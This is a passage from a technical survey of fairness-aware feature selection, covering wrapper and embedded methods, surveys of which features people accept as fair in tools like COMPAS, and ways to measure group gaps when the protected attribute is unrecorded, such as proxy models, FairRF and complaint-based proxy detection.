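Computing an occlusion score for every feature requires training one model per feature plus one with all of them. Little and colleagues instead train 2,000 small models, each on a random fifth of the records and a random fifth of the features. They compare the average bias of the models that lack a feature with the average over all models. This also helps when one feature can substitute for another, because a small model without postcode will usually lack district too. The method is worse at detecting bias that comes from a combination of features. Only about 4% of the small models contain both of any two features, so a pair like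 the coin-flip codes would have little effect on the averages.

The saving in computation is modest at best on these datasets, although Little and colleagues describe it as dramatic. Each small model uses 4% of the table, so 2,000 of them process as much data as 80 full models. Using full models instead would require 97 models for Adult (96 columns after conversion to yes-or-no variables) and only 57 for German Credit (56 columns). The saving becomes large when there are thousands of columns.

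### Greedy selection under fairness constraints

Forward selection is slow when there are many features, because each step trains a model for every remaining candidate. Choosing 20 of 1,000 features means training nearly 20,000 models. Quinzan, Khanna and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Feature Selection with Fairness Constraints*, avoid most of this work by using the gradient. They train one model on the current features, then find promising additions by calculating how steeply its fit would improve if each unused feature got a small weight. Their algorithm, FastOMP, also adds features in batches and runs many of the calculations in parallel.

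The fairness constraints specify which sets of features are allowed. An organisation might sort the features into clusters and allow at most two from each, or exclude sets that too many people consider unfair to use. The method requires that every subset of an allowed set is also allowed. A maximum per cluster meets this condition, but a limit on the demographic parity difference doesn't, because removing a feature can increase that difference. The constraints therefore don't control the fairness of the predictions, and Quinzan and colleagues acknowledge that a fair choice of features may not produce fair outcomes.

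They prove that the expected fit of the selected features is at least the following share of the best possible fit:

$$\frac{1}{1+p}\left(1 - e^{-(1-\varepsilon)^2 m^3/M^3}\right)$$

Here $p$ describes the constraint and equals 1 for quotas, $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance, and $m$ and $M$ are the smallest and largest curvature of the fit function. When the tolerance is close to zero, the worst-case guarantee is 32% of the best fit if the curvature is the same everywhere, and 6% if $m$ is half of $M$. Quinzan and colleagues found that the algorithm competed well with leading methods in practice.

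### Selecting features during training

An embedded method could combine the lasso's penalty with a penalty for unfairness and so avoid a separate search. For a linear model, it might minimise

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda\sum_i |w_i| + \mu\left|\sum_i w_i(\bar{x}_i^A - \bar{x}_i^B)\right|$$

where $\bar{x}_i^A$ and $\bar{x}_i^B$ are the averages of feature $i$ in the two groups. The last term is the gap between the groups' average scores, and $\mu$ sets its importance.

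This fairness penalty doesn't necessarily remove proxies, so an analyst can't rely on it to produce a list of features without them. Suppose two features are each one point higher on average in group A. With weights of 0.5 and −0.5, their effects on the gap between groups cancel out, so the model can keep both. The lasso penalty discourages this but doesn't rule it out.

FUFS, the unsupervised method from Xing and colleagues, also uses a recorded protected attribute and a penalty that reduces the number of selected features, but it doesn't train a predictive model. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* combines variable selection with fairness constraints on predictions when the protected attribute is unrecorded and must be inferred.

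### Computing cost and access to the protected attribute

The amount of computation varies widely between searches. The table uses German Credit, which has 20 or 21 features depending on the version.

| Search | Subsets tested |
|---|---|
| Every subset of 20 features | 1,048,575 |
| Genetic algorithm of Brookhouse and Freitas | 5,000 |
| Six-objective search of Njoku and colleagues | at most 968 |
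| Forward selection, continued to all 20 features | 210 |

The genetic algorithm trains three random forests per subset, or 15,000 per search. Brookhouse and Freitas repeated the search for each of ten test groups, training 150,000 forests for one protected attribute. On Adult, the genetic algorithm tests nearly a third as many subsets as an exhaustive search would, so it saves little computation. Communities and Crime has 128 features, which is too many for an exhaustive search, so a heuristic is necessary.

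A wrapper that scores fairness needs the protected attribute to select features and to check the results. FastOMP needs it for selection only if the analyst uses it to set the constraints. Embedded methods with a fairness penalty use it during training, when they also select features. Prediction requires the attribute only if it is one of the selected features. To avoid needing it then, an analyst must exclude it from the candidates. In their single-objective search, Rehman and colleagues instead kept gender in every subset.

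A wrapper's search needs the protected attribute only in the records used to measure fairness, so the models can train on records without it. An organisation could ask a sample of customers for their race or sex and use their records to measure each subset's fairness. A small sample, however, makes the search more likely to pick a subset whose measured gap is small by chance.

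## Letting people judge which features are fair to use

A wrapper can select a set of features that leads to equal treatment of two groups but includes facts many people would object to using. The questionnaire for COMPAS, the risk assessment tool behind the dataset of the same name, includes a question about whether the defendant's father or mother was ever arrested. Even if the answers had the same effect on every racial group, a defendant might reasonably object to staying in jail because of a parent's record.

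That objection concerns procedural fairness, the fairness of the decision process. Demographic parity and equalized odds measure distributive fairness, the fairness of the outcomes. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies and found that some computer scientists limit procedural fairness to the choice of input features, while social scientists usually include other criteria, such as whether decisions are consistent and can be reversed. Belitz and colleagues also call their weighted search procedurally fair, but it penalises measured gaps between groups and doesn't take anyone's opinion into account.

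Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues proposed asking people which features are fair to use in *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (2016). They developed the idea in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), arguing that the data alone can't show whether a feature is private, reflects a person's own choices, or can be assessed reliably. People have the background knowledge to judge these properties, but they are bad at predicting how a feature will affect decisions, so the method measures those effects from the data.

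### Three questions about each feature

Each respondent answers three yes-or-no questions about every feature:

1. Is it fair to use this feature?
2. Is it fair if it makes the predictions more accurate?
3. Is it fair if it makes one group more likely than another to be wrongly rated as high risk?

Let $U$ be all the respondents and $U_f$ those who answer yes to question 1 for feature $f$. The feature-apriori fairness of a set of features $F$ is the share of respondents who accept every feature in it:

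$$\text{score}(F) = \frac{\left|\bigcap_{f \in F} U_f\right|}{|U|}$$

Feature-accuracy fairness uses the same formula, but uses the answers to question 2 for any feature that increases accuracy. Feature-disparity fairness uses the answers to question 3 for any feature that widens the gap in error rates between groups. Both use the answers to question 1 for the remaining features.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues decide whether a feature increases accuracy by comparing a model that uses only that feature with one that uses none. They count an increase only if it exceeds 5% of the difference in accuracy between using all the features and using none. Respondents don't learn the size of the increase, although someone might accept the use of postcode if it raised accuracy by ten points but not if it raised it by one.

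### An example with five respondents

Suppose a lender asks five people about three features. The last two columns show whether they would accept postcode if it increased accuracy and if it widened the gap in errors. Their answers about income and years in job are the same for all three questions.

| Respondent | Income | Years in job | Postcode | Postcode, if more accurate | Postcode, if wider gap |
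|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | no | yes | no | no | no |

Income and years in job are each acceptable to 80% of respondents, but only 60% accept both. The next table gives the feature-apriori scores of four subsets, with invented accuracies. We assume that each unlisted subset is less accurate than a listed one with the same score.

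| Features used | Respondents who accept all of them | Score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.8 | 70% |
| Income, years in job | 1, 2, 3 | 0.6 | 72% |
| Income, postcode | 1, 4 | 0.4 | 76% |
| All three | 1 | 0.2 | 77% |

If postcode increases accuracy, the full set's feature-accuracy score is 0.6, because respondents 2 and 3 now accept postcode. If postcode widens the gap, the full set's feature-disparity score is 0, because the only respondent who still accepts postcode objects to years in job.

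The lender can then look for the most accurate model whose score is high enough:

$$\max_F\ \text{accuracy}(F) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 1 - \text{score}(F) \le t$$

With $t = 0.4$, the lender should use income and years in job. With $t = 0.6$, it should use income and postcode, even though more people accept the use of years in job than of postcode. The lender could also set a minimum accuracy and look for the highest score.

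With 30 features, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues can't try every subset, so they use a faster search that relies on a property called submodularity. Here it means that adding a feature to a set never brings in more new objectors than adding it to a smaller set within that one. Three of the five respondents object to postcode, for example, but adding it to income brings in only two new objectors, because respondent 5 has already objected to income. Accuracy follows a similar pattern only approximately, so the theoretical guarantees for the search don't strictly apply. But in tests, the faster search came close to the best results from an exhaustive one.

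### Which features people accept, and the cost in accuracy

The 2016 survey asked 100 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, about nine features in the COMPAS dataset. The third question specified that the feature would make Black people more likely than white people to get a high risk rating. The table shows the percentage who considered each feature fair.

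| Feature | Fair if it increases disparity | Fair to use | Fair if more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | 83% | 95% | 93% |
| Description of the charge | 71% | 86% | 92% |
| Degree of the charge | 69% | 85% | 91% |
| Juvenile felonies | 61% | 74% | 80% |
| Juvenile misdemeanours | 53% | 65% | 71% |
| Other juvenile offences | 52% | 63% | 69% |
| Age | 32% | 44% | 61% |
| Gender | 24% | 26% | 55% |
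| Race | 17% | 21% | 42% |

When told that a feature would improve accuracy, twice as many respondents accepted the use of race, and a narrow majority accepted the use of gender. The 2018 study asked 200 workers about each of two datasets, COMPAS and New York police records of people stopped and searched for weapons. The pattern was similar for the police records, where respondents preferred features directly related to the suspected crime over vaguer ones such as "acting furtively", and rated sex and race lower still.

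To measure the loss in accuracy, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues trained a logistic regression on each of the 512 subsets of the nine COMPAS features. Accuracy was 55.6% with no features and 68.1% with the best subset, which included age, sex and race. Only 12% of respondents accepted everything in that subset. The best model without age, sex or race reached 64.5%. A model that used only the number of prior offences, which 95% accepted, reached 63.0%. Using only the most widely accepted feature therefore loses about 40% of the accuracy that the best subset gains over using no features. Age probably explains much of the loss, since accuracy in the 2018 study rose sharply once the limit was loose enough to allow age as a feature.

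### Why people consider a feature fair

*Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 576 people about ten features from the full COMPAS questionnaire, none of which was race or gender. The respondents were 196 Mechanical Turk workers and 380 members of a survey panel chosen to resemble the US population. The table shows the workers' ratings, leaving out neutral answers.

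| Feature | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of the neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

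Respondents also rated each feature on eight properties. Relevance had the strongest effect: each extra point on a seven-point scale multiplied the odds that a respondent would call the feature fair by 2.47. The multiplier was 1.29 for causing the outcome, 1.27 for reliability and 1.18 for being under the person's control. Respondents were less likely to accept a feature if they thought it was private (0.95) or could trap people in a vicious cycle (0.84).

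The two remaining properties, whether using the feature could harm protected groups and whether group membership could cause the feature, had no significant effect. Surveys may therefore fail to catch proxies. Respondents in 2016 did turn against features when told that using them would increase racial disparity, so people seem to need that information stated explicitly.

*The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains* (Albach, 2021) extended the survey to 2,157 workers and six kinds of decision, including bail, loans and hospital care. The properties had similar importance in all six, and a model trained on answers about one kind of decision predicted fairness judgements about another with about 80% accuracy. Relevance alone usually predicted the judgements better than the other seven properties together, and so did "increases accuracy" when it replaced relevance.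 People may therefore be accepting the features they expect to be useful. If so, the survey partly measures people's guesses about accuracy, which a data scientist could measure directly.

### Disagreement between respondents

The workers in the 576-person survey were almost evenly split on whether using a defendant's personality is fair, and agreed strongly only on current charges and the defendant's own criminal history. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argue that people disagree mostly about the properties of features, and judge fairness from those properties in similar ways. Their evidence is that a single model correctly predicted 88% of the workers' fairness judgements from how the workers rated those properties. Always predicting "fair" would have been right about 57% of the time, counting neutral ratings as fair.

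People disagreed most about causal questions, such as whether a feature causes people to break their bail conditions. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues hope better data could settle these questions and bring fairness judgements closer together. The same disagreement would make it hard to choose a causal graph or a list of admissible features that everyone accepts.

This hope is probably too optimistic. Relevance matters most, and whether a parent's arrest is "relevant" to bail is partly a moral question. Respondents may also call a feature irrelevant because they already consider it unfair. A separate survey without the fairness question produced similar property ratings, which suggests that asking about fairness doesn't change them much. But people can have a moral reaction to a feature without being asked whether it is fair.

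The answers also depend on who takes the survey. With the property ratings held equal, the odds of calling a feature fair were 1.54 times as high for members of the representative panel as for Mechanical Turk workers, and panel members agreed with each other less. For *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues surveyed 329 Americans in December 2021 about eight COMPAS features. The average rating rose by 0.24 points out of seven with each step from "very liberal" to "very conservative" on a five-point scale. The ranking of features hardly changed, so politics affects where a cut-off falls more than it affects the ranking.

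People who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.82 points lower than others did. They made up only 15% of the sample, even though the researchers had tried to recruit people with experience of the justice system. A survey that counts everyone equally gives such people little influence.

A convenience sample can differ greatly from the people affected. In the 2016 sample, only 3 of the 100 respondents were Black, compared with 51% of the defendants in the data. If a sample is 95% white, a feature that every non-white respondent rejects can still score 0.95. Of the 16 non-white respondents in 2016, 63% accepted the use of prior offences if it increased racial disparity, compared with 87% of white respondents. With so few non-white respondents, the difference could be due to chance.

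Grgić-Hlača and colleagues reply that the method doesn't depend on crowd workers and that an organisation could survey experts or any other group. In the later study, they recommend including people with different political views and people with direct experience of the decision. Discussion may also help. Albach describes an experiment by Van Berkel and colleagues in which groups of three discussed features before voting again. Some participants changed their minds, but several features remained contested.

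Bian and You (2025) object in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* that the three scores may reflect respondents' hidden prejudices and that opinions can change as people learn more. In an experiment reported in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), telling people that hiring is unjust to marginalised groups lowered their rating of its procedural fairness by 0.29 points. The effect was small and concerned hiring in general, but it suggests that a survey's introduction can influence the answers.

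Researchers can't safely rely on their intuitions instead of asking people. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, asked people about cases where equally accurate models disagree about the same person. Earlier academic work suggested that this disagreement would make using such a model seem inappropriate, but respondents worried instead about the fairness of the model's outcomes.

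### Accepted features can still be proxies

In both datasets of the 2018 study, models using feature sets with high acceptance had small gaps in error rates between white and non-white people. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues attribute this to the accepted features having little connection to race, and they don't expect the result to hold in general. Another likely reason is that the sets with high acceptance are small, and a model with little information makes similar predictions for everyone.

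A feature that people accept as fair can still be a proxy for a protected attribute. In the COMPAS data, nearly everyone accepts the number of prior offences, but Khodadadian and colleagues gave it the second-highest discrimination value of their five features. If police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, a record of past arrests will reflect that, however relevant it seems. Respondents also judge features one at a time, so they have no reason to reject two that look harmless but reveal a person's group when combined.

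An organisation can ask all three questions and calculate the feature-apriori and feature-accuracy scores without knowing anyone's protected attribute. To calculate the feature-disparity score, it must know each person's group during selection so that it can tell which features widen the gap between groups. Training and prediction need the protected attribute only if it is one of the selected features, which could happen if the minimum score is low. Checking outcomes for each group always requires the attribute.

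*Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) notes that methods for ensuring procedural fairness are still scarce, and describes a newer approach that uses explanation techniques to examine how a trained model reaches its decisions. As Bian and You describe it, this approach compares how much each feature contributes to predictions in the two groups. It requires data on group membership but no survey, so it can't show whether people would object to a feature that the model uses in the same way for everyone.

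## Selecting features when group membership is not recorded

Most of the methods described so far use group membership to select features. An organisation without this data still has options, which depend on what other information it has.

| What the organisation knows | What it can select | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The attribute for a sample of people | Features, using any earlier method on the sample | The gap between groups, within sampling error, if the sample is random |
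| Names, addresses or other data from which to infer the attribute | Features that give small gaps between the inferred groups | The true gap, if the errors of inference meet certain conditions |
| Which features are related to the attribute | Features to delete, or to keep under a penalty | A limit on the correlation between predictions and the attribute, usually a loose one |
| Nothing about the attribute | Features that expose large differences in performance | Nothing about any particular group |

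### Asking a sample

A bank with 50,000 customers could ask 2,000 of them for their race, use those records to score or test features, and then train the final model on all customers without using race. If the sample has 1,000 people from each of two groups and the model approves about half of them, the standard error of the gap in approval rates is 2.2 percentage points. With 100 people from each group it is 7.1 points, which is too large to choose between similar feature subsets.

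These figures assume a random sample. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) mentions that YouTube asks its creators to volunteer demographic information. People who answer such a request may differ from those who don't, and a larger sample doesn't correct that.

### A proxy model that is right 80% of the time

When group membership is not recorded, many companies use a proxy model to predict it from other data. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2022) note in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* that Meta predicts race from zip codes and census data, and that finance companies commonly use surnames and locations.

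Inferring group membership can make a gap between groups look smaller or larger than it is. For example, the lender in the first section approves everyone in the north of a city and no one else. Groups A and B have 500 people each, and 80% of A and 20% of B live in the north, so the true demographic parity difference is 0.60. Suppose the lender doesn't know anyone's group and tries two proxy models, each of which infers the correct group for 80% of the people in each group.

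One model predicts group membership from names, and its mistakes are unrelated to where people live. It labels 500 people A, of whom 400 belong to A and 100 to B. The lender approves 320 of those 400 and 20 of those 100, or 68% of everyone labelled A. By the same calculation, it approves 32% of those labelled B, so the measured gap is 0.36.

The other model predicts A for everyone in the north and B for everyone else. The lender approves everyone labelled A and no one labelled B, so the measured gap is 1.00. The two models are equally accurate, but the first understates the gap by 40% and the second overstates it by two thirds.

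Zhu and colleagues derive a limit on the error for cases like the name-based model, where mistakes are unrelated to the decision among people of the same group:

$$\text{error in the gap} \le \text{true gap} \times (e_A + e_B)$$

Here $e_A$ is the share of people labelled A who belong to B, and $e_B$ is the share of people labelled B who belong to A. Both are 0.2 in the example, so the error is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. The error is larger for small minorities. If A has 900 people and B has 100, a model that is right for 80% of each group labels 260 people B, but only 80 of them belong to B. The measured gap is then 0.17 instead of 0.60.

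If there are two groups and the mistakes in inferring membership are unrelated to the model's predictions, every measured fairness gap shrinks by the same proportion, so a wrapper would still rank feature subsets correctly by fairness. Otherwise the ranking can be wrong too. When Zhu and colleagues inferred race from last names in COMPAS, some models with true gaps above 0.10 appeared to have gaps of 0.02, and random forests looked fairer than decision trees when they were less fair.

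### Probabilities instead of guesses

A proxy model can also give probabilities. If it gives someone an 80% chance of belonging to A, an analyst can count that person as 0.8 of a member of A and 0.2 of a member of B. The table shows how this weighting affects the measured gap in the same example, where the true gap is 0.60.

| Information used | Gap from guesses | Gap from probabilities |
|---|---|---|
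| District | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Name | 0.36 | 0.22 |

Estimating group membership from district now gives the correct count: the 500 northerners the lender approves are counted as 400 members of A and 100 of B. Estimates from names are less accurate than before. Of the 500 people approved, 340 have names labelled A and 160 have names labelled B, which gives an estimate of 304 members of A instead of 400. The estimate is too low because, among people with the same name, those in the north are more likely to belong to A, and the name-based model does not account for this.

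Diana and colleagues give a general condition, called multiaccuracy, for a proxy model that predicts group membership. For demographic parity, the proxy's probabilities must, for every classifier under consideration, add up to the true number of people from each group among those the classifier approves. The proxy doesn't have to identify any individual's group correctly, so the condition can hold even when the attribute is hard to predict.

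They propose that a team whose records include the attribute train such a proxy model and pass it to teams that lack the attribute. If the estimated rate for each group is within 0.02 of the truth, the estimated gap is within 0.04 of the true gap. In principle, another team could then run a wrapper on the probabilities, provided the condition holds for the models trained on every feature subset the wrapper might try. If the fairness criterion is equal error rates, the probabilities must also add up correctly among the people a model gets wrong. Who those people are depends on the outcome, so the first team needs examples of the outcomes that the other teams want to predict.

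### Correcting the gap with three weak proxy models

Zhu and colleagues instead estimate the error rates of proxy models without knowing anyone's group, then use those estimates to correct the measured gap. Their method needs three proxy models that each do better than random guessing. Among people of the same group, the three must make mistakes independently and at the same rates.

Three models are enough because their guesses can form eight patterns, such as A-A-B. The shares of the eight patterns add up to 1, so they give seven equations. Even if the models had different error rates, there would be only seven unknowns: the size of group A and two error rates for each model. Two models would give three equations for five unknowns. In the name-based example, knowing the error rates lets the analyst recover the true gap as 0.36 / (1 − 0.40) = 0.60.

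On COMPAS, Zhu and colleagues used three models that guess race from names, with an average accuracy of 69%, to measure demographic parity for seven sets of predictions with true gaps of about 0.2. Uncorrected estimates were off by 41% to 51% of the true gap, and estimates with a simplified correction were off by 11% to 31%. The version of the correction closest to the theory, which estimates error rates separately for each predicted outcome, did slightly worse than no correction on two of the seven sets. All three models use names, so their mistakes probably aren't independent. Using uncorrected probabilities was worse than using guesses (see the "Name" row of the table).

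Zhu and colleagues also tested the method on photographs of faces, using random noise to create proxy models with independent mistakes. The simplified correction cut the error from 78% of the true gap to 9% when the models were right only 58% of the time, but raised it from 7% to 21% when they were right 82% of the time. They recommend a correction mainly when a proxy model is wrong at least 15% of the time or the gap is at least 0.1.

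Some researchers prefer weak proxy models because a guess that is often wrong reveals little about a person. If a model guesses a person's group wrongly 40% of the time, whatever the group, its guess changes the odds that the person belongs to that group by a factor of at most 1.5.

### Keeping related features under a penalty

An organisation may have no proxy model but know from experience which features are related to the attribute. The obvious response is to delete them. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Fair Classifiers Without Sensitive Attributes*, keep them as inputs but penalise the model when its predictions vary with them. Their method is called FairRF, short for Fairness with Related Features, and is unrelated to a later random-forest method with the same name. It minimises

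$$\text{prediction error} + \eta\sum_j \lambda_j\left|\sum_i (x_{ij}-\bar{x}_j)(\hat{y}_i-\bar{y})\right| + \beta\sum_j \lambda_j^2$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the value of related feature $j$ for person $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is that person's predicted probability, and $\bar{x}_j$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages of each. The term between the bars is zero when the predictions and the feature are uncorrelated. The weights $\lambda_j$ add up to 1, and the algorithm adjusts them during training.

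FairRF is based on the theory that if predictions are uncorrelated with a feature, they can't be strongly correlated with anything that is itself strongly correlated with that feature. If the feature's correlation with the protected attribute is $r$, the correlation between predictions and the attribute is at most $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. This limit is 0.31 for $r = 0.95$ but 0.81 for $r = 0.58$, which rules out very little.

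The learned weights can weaken this guarantee further. Suppose the terms between the bars are 0.1 for one feature and 0.5 for another, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The algorithm then gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3, so the feature that influences predictions more gets the smaller penalty. In one experiment on Adult, the relationship column got a weight of zero despite its correlation of 0.58 with sex. Age and class of employer, with correlations of 0.05 and 0.14, shared nearly all the weight. With those two features, the theory guarantees only that the correlation between predictions and sex is at most 0.99. Zhao and colleagues present the zero weight as a sensible balance, since the relationship column is important for accuracy.

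The table compares FairRF with deleting the related features and with a model that has the same kind of penalty but uses the true attribute. Each cell gives accuracy, the gap in true positive rates and the demographic parity difference. Zhao and colleagues calculate the gaps from average predicted probabilities instead of final decisions.

| Approach | Adult (sex) | COMPAS (race) | Law school admissions (sex) |
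|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness step | 0.856 / 0.046 / 0.089 | 0.681 / 0.242 / 0.171 | 0.805 / 0.042 / 0.016 |
| Related features deleted | 0.801 / 0.124 / 0.071 | 0.595 / 0.205 / 0.185 | 0.763 / 0.037 / 0.015 |
| FairRF | 0.832 / 0.025 / 0.066 | 0.661 / 0.166 / 0.143 | 0.796 / 0.023 / 0.007 |
| Penalty on the true attribute | 0.845 / 0.040 / 0.058 | 0.674 / 0.154 / 0.122 | 0.801 / 0.014 / 0.004 |

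Deleting the features lowered accuracy by four to nine percentage points and widened one of the gaps on both Adult and COMPAS. FairRF lowered accuracy by one to two and a half points and narrowed every gap.

It is less clear that expert knowledge was responsible. On Adult, the experts chose age, relationship and marital status. When Zhao and colleagues applied the penalty to random features instead, the demographic parity difference was smaller (0.057), but the gap in true positive rates was larger (0.041). A penalty on almost any feature may pull the predicted probabilities closer together, which narrows the difference between the groups' averages. On COMPAS, however, random features barely helped.

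FairRF keeps every feature in the model, so it isn't a feature selection method, but it is a direct alternative to deleting features. Training doesn't use the protected attribute, but choosing the settings $\eta$ and $\beta$ is harder without it. In the experiment on learned weights, Zhao and colleagues searched for settings that gave fair results without much loss of accuracy, and that search requires knowing group membership.

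### Inferring groups within a sparse linear model

*Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* also starts from related features, but uses them to infer the groups, and adds variable selection. A generalized linear model adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a prediction. Linear and logistic regression are the best-known examples. "High-dimensional" means that there may be more features than records. The method works as follows:

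1. It infers each person's group from auxiliary features, whose distribution should differ between groups. A mixture model treats the records as a blend of $K$ groups, each with its own averages or category frequencies. The algorithm guesses these, calculates each person's probability of belonging to each group, re-estimates the groups from those probabilities, and repeats until the numbers settle.
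2. It removes from every feature the part that the group probabilities predict. If income averages 50,000 in one group and 40,000 in the other, an income of 48,000 becomes −2,000 for someone who certainly belongs to the first group and 8,000 for someone who certainly belongs to the second.
3. It trains the model on these adjusted features and the group probabilities, and limits how far predictions can depend on the inferred groups.

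The probability in step 1 is

$$\hat{a}_{ik} = \frac{p_k f_k(x_i)}{\sum_l p_l f_l(x_i)}$$

where $p_k$ is the size of group $k$ and $f_k(x_i)$ is how likely person $i$'s auxiliary features are in that group. Suppose two equally large groups have averages of 0 and 2 on a normally distributed feature, with a standard deviation of 1. Someone with a value of 1.5 then has a 73% probability of belonging to the second group.

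The fairness constraint enters in step 3. For numerical outcomes, the inferred groups may explain at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the variation in predictions. For yes-or-no outcomes, the model minimises

$$\text{logistic loss} + \lambda\,\|\hat{A}^{\top} C\hat{\pi}\|$$

where $\hat{A}$ holds the group probabilities, $\hat{\pi}$ holds the predicted probabilities and $C$ subtracts their average. The penalty is zero when predictions are uncorrelated with the inferred groups.

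The method selects features with SEMMS, an existing procedure, rather than with a penalty like the lasso's. SEMMS writes each weight as $\beta_j = u_j\gamma_j$, where $\gamma_j$ is −1, 0 or 1, and estimates the prior probability of each value of $\gamma_j$ from the data. It drops features with $\gamma_j = 0$.

In the paper's only test of selection on real data, SEMMS chose the features before any fairness steps were applied, although the paper describes the fairness constraint as guiding the selection towards features that reveal less about the group. Selection that ignores groups can pick proxies for group membership. In one simulation with 100 records and 104 features, the outcome depended partly on a feature whose average differed strongly between groups. A second feature, whose average differed twice as much, had no effect on the outcome. SEMMS still selected the second feature in about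 half the runs, probably because its correlation with the first was about 0.92.

The method does more than select features, because step 2 also changes their values. At prediction time, the system must estimate each new applicant's group to adjust their features, so it needs the auxiliary features even if SEMMS discards them.

### What the theorems and results establish

The theorems cover three questions. One is whether the data can determine the groups at all. For $K$ groups and $D$ categorical features, where feature $d$ has $M_d$ categories, the paper requires

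$$M_1 M_2 \cdots M_D - 1 \;\ge\; (K-1) + K\left[(M_1-1) + \cdots + (M_D-1)\right]$$

The left side is the number of frequencies an analyst can observe, and the right side is the number of unknowns. With two groups, one yes-or-no feature is too few to meet the condition and three are enough, for the same reason that Zhu and colleagues need three proxy models. The groups can't be recovered unless the condition is met, and even then recovery isn't guaranteed.

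The inferred group may also be wrong, especially when the groups are similar. With two equally large groups and one normally distributed feature, the group averages must be about 3.3 standard deviations apart to infer membership with 95% accuracy. Real groups can be much closer. On Adult, the method's AUC for sex was 0.70, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.74 standard deviations.

The remaining theorems give the loss of predictive power. Suppose one feature with weight $\beta$ predicts the outcome, its average differs by $\mu$ between two groups, and a share $p$ of people belong to one of them. $R^2$, the share of variation in the outcome that the model explains, is

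$$R^2_{\text{before}} = \frac{\beta^2\left(p(1-p)\mu^2+\sigma^2\right)}{\beta^2\left(p(1-p)\mu^2+\sigma^2\right)+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}, \qquad R^2_{\text{after}} = \frac{\beta^2\sigma^2}{\beta^2\left(p(1-p)\mu^2+\sigma^2\right)+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the feature's variance within each group and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the noise. With equal groups, $\mu = 2$ and the other values set to 1, removing the group difference cuts $R^2$ from 0.67 to 0.33. This calculation uses the true groups. No theorem in the paper covers the loss, or the remaining unfairness, when the groups are inferred.

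The inference was weak on real data, with an AUC of 0.70 for sex on Adult, 0.62 for race on COMPAS and 0.57 for sex on a dataset of heart patients. Ceccon and colleagues reached 0.93 for sex on Adult by training on labelled examples. A mixture model is fitted without labels and finds the strongest clusters. With age, relationship and marital status as auxiliary features, those clusters may separate married from single people better than men from women.

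The reported trade-offs look good, but neither fairness measure is directly comparable with most of the competing results. Accuracy was 0.837 on Adult and 0.678 on COMPAS, with equalized odds differences of 0.025 and 0.130 and listed demographic parity values of 0.058 and 0.132. The demographic parity values for this method are distances between the inferred groups, whereas most of the competing figures are the ones Zhao and colleagues published for the true groups. Their equalized odds figures also measure only the gap in true positive rates. According to the paper, errors in the inferred groups may limit the protection of the real ones.

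The heart data are the only real test of the selection step. SEMMS reduced 279 features to six for 452 patients. A stronger penalty then narrowed the gap between the inferred groups and raised the error rate. The inferred groups predicted sex only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.57), so this result is little evidence of a narrower gap between men and women. The method also chose its auxiliary feature automatically, using a rule that favours the grouping with the smallest gap, and a random grouping would do well under that rule.

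### Using complaints to find proxies

An organisation that does not know anyone's group membership may still receive complaints about biased decisions. In *Interventional Fairness with Indirect Knowledge of Unobserved Protected Attributes*, Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues (2021), who also developed SeqSel, use these complaints as indirect knowledge of the protected attribute. They assume that the people whose decisions are flagged as biased come from the same disadvantaged group.

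Suppose race affects both postcode and surname, and neither affects the other. The two are then linked in the full data, even when other recorded features are held fixed. Everyone in the complaints has the same race, so the link disappears there. The algorithm tests every pair of features for this pattern. It marks both as proxies if they are linked in the full data whichever other features it holds fixed, but independent among the complaints for some choice of features to hold fixed.

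The test fails if the person who flagged the decisions relied on both features. For example, a manager who flags a rejected applicant because of an unusual combination of surname and postcode creates a new association between the two features among the complaints. Galhotra and colleagues prove that the basic algorithm finds a proxy if another proxy has no direct causal link to it and the person flagging decisions relied on at most one of the two.

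An analyst can then treat the proxies as the protected attribute and apply an existing method. Galhotra and colleagues prove that if these proxies have no causal effect on a classifier's output once the admissible features are fixed, the classifier is also causally fair with respect to the hidden attribute. For feature selection, this could mean running SeqSel with postcode and surname in place of race.

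The guarantee depends heavily on who complains and how many people do. If people from several groups complain, the link between proxies remains. If few people complain, the test may miss links and flag harmless features. With 40 complaints, it would usually miss a correlation of 0.2. The basic algorithm is also slow because, with 20 features, each pair has 262,144 possible sets of other features to hold fixed. A refined version needs far fewer tests when most features have few direct causal links.

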